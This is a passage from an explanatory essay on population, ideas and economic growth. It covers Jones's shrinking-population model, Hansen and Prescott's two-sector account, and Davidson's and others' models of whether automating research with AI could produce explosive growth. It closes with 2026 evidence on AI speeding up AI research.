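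The ceiling exists because a population shrinking by 1% a year will live a finite total of person-years, equal to 100 years at today's population. With these values, income per person can therefore never rise further than it would in a century with a constant population. Diminishing returns lower the ceiling but do not cause it. Even with φ at 1, income per person levels off at 2.7 times what it is today.

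Jones also finds that if a society subsidises larger families early enough, population and incomes can both grow forever. If it waits until technology is improving by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that an additional child's ideas add almost nothing and no longer justify the cost of raising more children.

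The number of researchers can grow even while the population falls. China and India have only begun to use their scientific talent, many women have faced barriers to becoming inventors, and education could bring more people into research everywhere. Using this large pool of talent would raise the limit on income but not remove it. If the number of researchers rose tenfold at once and then fell by 1% a year, the final level of income in Jones's formula would be 3.1 times today's, compared with 1.6 times without the tenfold rise.

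Experience in shrinking countries provides little evidence for or against the theory. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* notes that Japan's population has been falling for 15 years and China's for four, and that income per person need not fall with it. This is consistent with Jones's model, which predicts stagnation rather than decline unless knowledge is lost, as it was in Tasmania. A single country can also keep using ideas from the rest of the world, so the relevant population is that of all idea-producing countries combined.

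World population may not shrink by 1% a year for a long time, if ever. In the UN's projections, it is only about 1% below its peak by 2100. Jones says his results are "not a forecast". He mentions that AI could take over producing ideas, death rates could fall close to zero, and groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, could become a larger share of the population.

### Was population the cause?

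Everything so far assumes that having more people sped up technological progress. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) explains the end of stagnation without this assumption. In its model, the same good can be made in two ways. Farms use land, labour and machines, while factories need only labour and machines. At first, factory methods are too unproductive to be worth using, so people farm, and population growth cancels out any gain in income per person. Once factories become profitable, workers and machines move into them, land stops holding back growth, and incomes rise.

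Technology in both sectors improves at fixed rates, regardless of population size. In the paper's preliminary version, Hansen and Prescott (1998) set these rates at about 0.09% a year for farms and 1.2% for factories to match English data before 1800 and data from industrial economies after 1945. Within three generations of the first factory, farms use less than 1% of the economy's labour and machines.

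The record fits this account well in some respects. English real wages were about the same in 1264 as in the late 1700s, and output per hour then rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. American farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 but only 9% in 1990, which is hard to reconcile with the constant share for land in Kremer's model. If this account is right, population growth rose because technology improved, and the correlation Kremer found does not show that people caused the acceleration. The transition would still explain why population growth slowed, but there would have been no ideas feedback loop for it to break.

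But the model leaves a good deal unexplained. It assumes the faster progress of factory technology, which must have been under way long before anyone used the technology. At 1.2% a year, factory methods would have improved about 150,000-fold in the thousand years before the first factory opened. The model also doesn't explain why technology was simpler in Tasmania than in mainland Australia, or why the demographic transition happened. Hansen and Prescott set population growth to rise and then fall with income, to match historical data, and say that their theory is "silent" on why it falls.

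Kremer's own tests allow for a combination of the two. He found no break at 1800 when he used all his data, but he could find one when he left out the decades after 1960. He suggested that research may have become more productive around the time of the Industrial Revolution, or that a group of related inventions arrived together. In either case, population could have driven the slow acceleration before 1800, and something else could have driven the sudden one after it.

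The two accounts also predict different outcomes if the number of researchers stops growing. Technological progress should slow in Jones's model and continue at the same rate in Hansen and Prescott's. So far no one has been able to test this, because the number of researchers kept growing long after the birth rate fell.

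## Whether AI could restore the feedback

Slower population growth need not mean fewer researchers if machines can do research. Davidson wrote his 2021 report to find out whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss that possibility. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50% chance that by 2050 AI would drive GWP growth of 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. His main argument has five steps:

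1. Growth sped up for thousands of years because there were increasing returns to accumulable inputs. People, machines and technology all increased when output did.
2. It stopped speeding up after about 1880, when extra output no longer led to extra people in the leading economies.
3. Companies could build AI that replaces human labour and use the extra output to build more of it, as they do with machines.
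4. Research gets harder as technology advances, but not fast enough to cancel the effect of a growing AI workforce.
5. Growth would therefore speed up again, and could exceed 30% a year.

Anyone who accepts Hansen and Prescott's account of the Industrial Revolution will reject the first step, because in their model population has no effect on technology. Davidson's second argument avoids this dispute. In the standard models of modern growth, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are eventually too few workers to use them all. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears, and most of the models then predict explosive growth.

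He also argues that the growth rate has risen too much in the past to rule out another rise. In Roodman's data, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The early dates are only as reliable as the ancient population figures, but the overall increase is not in doubt.

Most economists did not expect such growth, but the most comprehensive survey Davidson found is poor evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most human work. Every expert surveyed thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. However, the organisers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned advanced AI.

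### AI workers as a population

An AI worker is a running copy of a trained model, so the size of an AI workforce depends on the number of chips and how much computing each copy needs. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies almost immediately. The human population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, which doubles it in about 33 years, and a newborn takes more than two decades to become a researcher.

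Richer parents had fewer children, but a richer company buys more chips to run AI as long as the extra work is worth more than it costs.

An AI workforce can also double without new chips if researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The main limits are the supply of chips and electricity, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so a million copies may produce fewer ideas than a million different people.

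### How much automation is enough

The least certain step is the claim that research does not get harder too quickly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, turn it into a condition that depends on how much of the work AI does. They call any super-exponential growth "explosive", which is a weaker standard than 30% a year. Growth becomes super-exponential if

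f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1–α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip research and f_A in research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly research in its field gets harder. If β is 2, doubling the level of technology quadruples the research needed for the next 1% gain. Here α is capital's share of output, not the exponent on population in Kremer's model.

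The condition comes from tracing a 1% increase in AI labour through the feedback loop. Research effort on software rises by f_S%, where f_S is the share of that work done by AI. Each 1% improvement in software makes further research β_S% harder, so software improves by f_S/β_S% before the added difficulty offsets the added effort. Chips improve by f_H/β_H% in the same way.

The other two terms reflect increases in economic output, some of which pay for more chips. AI labour in production raises output by f_Y%. General technology improves by f_A/β_A%, and output rises by more than that because a richer economy also builds more machines. Dividing by 1 – α accounts for those machines.

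Better software, better chips and more chips all increase AI labour, so the left side of the condition is the percentage by which a 1% increase in AI labour eventually increases AI labour again. If this percentage is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the rounds get smaller, and long-run growth again depends on the number of human researchers.

The table uses β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and α of about a third. It shows the share of tasks AI would have to do if it did the same share in every field listed and none in other fields.

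| Where AI does the work | Left side of the condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 7.5 f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100% is exactly on the edge |
| General research only | 0.5 f | Not enough even at 100% |

Chip research has such a large effect because dividing by a β_H of 0.2 is the same as multiplying by five. That value matches a finding by Bloom and colleagues that for decades the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while research effort grew by only about 7%. If further progress on chips is much harder, the thresholds are much higher. With β_H at 1, for example, AI would have to do 29% of tasks everywhere instead of 13%.

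With β_S at 1, software research alone produces exponential growth, because doubling the quality of software doubles both the AI workforce and the work needed for the next gain. The growth rate would rise if β_S were slightly below 1 and fall if it were slightly above.

Passing the threshold means that growth will accelerate, but not necessarily soon, so Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity occurs within six years. Under these assumptions and with the values in the table, the left side of the condition would be 1.32, with 1 from software, 0.25 from chips and 0.07 from everything else.

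The six-year figure assumes that AI already does all software research, so it is not a forecast that starts in 2026. The result also depends heavily on β_S. If β_S is 1.5, the left side falls to 0.99 and there is no singularity.

Nobody knows β_S that precisely. AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made their software better. If much of the improvement came from larger experiments, extra AI researchers without extra chips would achieve less than the formula implies.

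### Automating production or research

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of economic models, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, while automating research alone may not. This may seem surprising, since new ideas drive long-run growth in most of the models discussed so far.

An example shows why production matters so much. Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines. The economy invests 24% of its output, its machines are worth three years of output, and 5% of them wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 24/3 − 5, or 3% a year, and output grows at the same rate. If better technology lets the same machines produce twice as much, growth rises to 11% a year. If they produce four times as much, it rises to 27%.

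Technology raises the growth rate in this economy, whereas in an ordinary one it raises only the level of income. Growth therefore accelerates even if people still do all the research and make slow progress.

If AI automates only research, people still have to produce the goods. Ideas arrive faster for a while, but each further gain takes more research, and the extra output from those ideas is too small to fund it. In the condition above, the last term cannot exceed about 0.5. Chips are the main exception, because research on them directly increases the AI workforce and has been unusually productive.

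### Tasks that only people can do

Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern economist who commented on Davidson's report, had earlier written *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. The paper argues that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. In it, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest of the economy, even if there are few of them.

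Suppose one unit of output takes ten hours of work, spread over tasks that are all necessary. If AI does five of those hours at no cost, output per worker at most doubles. If AI does nine, each worker can produce ten times as much, but further improvement in AI at those same tasks does not raise output per worker any more.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much this matters in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2025). They calibrated a model to the history of U.S. automation and let machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates in their model, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

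The usual reply is that the limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. In the ten-hour example, output per worker grows by 30% a year as long as the hours of human work needed per unit fall by 23% a year. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent super-exponential growth if automation advances fast enough.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast automation will happen. Jones and Tonetti's model produces a slow acceleration partly because they fitted it to a history in which machines took over human tasks slowly. Its results are a good guide if AI spreads like earlier technologies, but not if a single system can learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years. Even then, people may still do some tasks because customers want a person or the law requires one.

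### Energy, land and regulation

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is not justified. The questions they left open included regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

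Limits on energy would eventually stop explosive growth, but they need not prevent it from starting. Sunlight brings the Earth nearly 9,000 times as much power as people use today. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach that total in about 35 years, and waste heat would become a serious problem well before then. The pace of construction would be a more immediate difficulty. Growth of 30% a year doubles output every 2.6 years, so industry would have to build power stations, mines and factories far faster than it does now.

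Land matters less to production now than it did in farming economies. If land's share of output is a tenth, Kremer's model with machines added still gives super-exponential growth, provided that the number of workers grows with output, as it would with AI workers.

Regulation is a stronger objection, because governments could limit chip factories and data centres, which are large and easy to find. But a country that did so alone would fall behind economically. If its economy grew by 3% a year and a rival's by 30%, the ratio of the rival's economy to its own would increase tenfold within ten years. Slowing growth by law would therefore probably require an agreement among the main AI-producing countries.

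### Evidence from late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish data on how much of their own research AI can do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs trained models.

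These figures measure AI's success on tasks that researchers chose to give it, not f_S, the share of all software research that AI does. They also exclude projects that take days or weeks. They do show that the range of work AI can do without help is growing quickly.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. By those estimates, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

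Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

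METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, may be less than a year away. That is possible, but a doubled pace does not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because AI assistance could double the speed of research once even if the left side of the condition stayed below 1. The better test is whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve.

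*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November 2026. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people could still be directing most of the work.

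World output has shown no comparable acceleration. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, close to the rate of about 3% that Davidson took as normal in 2021. This is only weak evidence against his argument, which is about AI that can replace human workers across the economy. AI research is such a small part of world output that even doubling its pace would barely affect the total until AI also did much of the work of producing goods and services.
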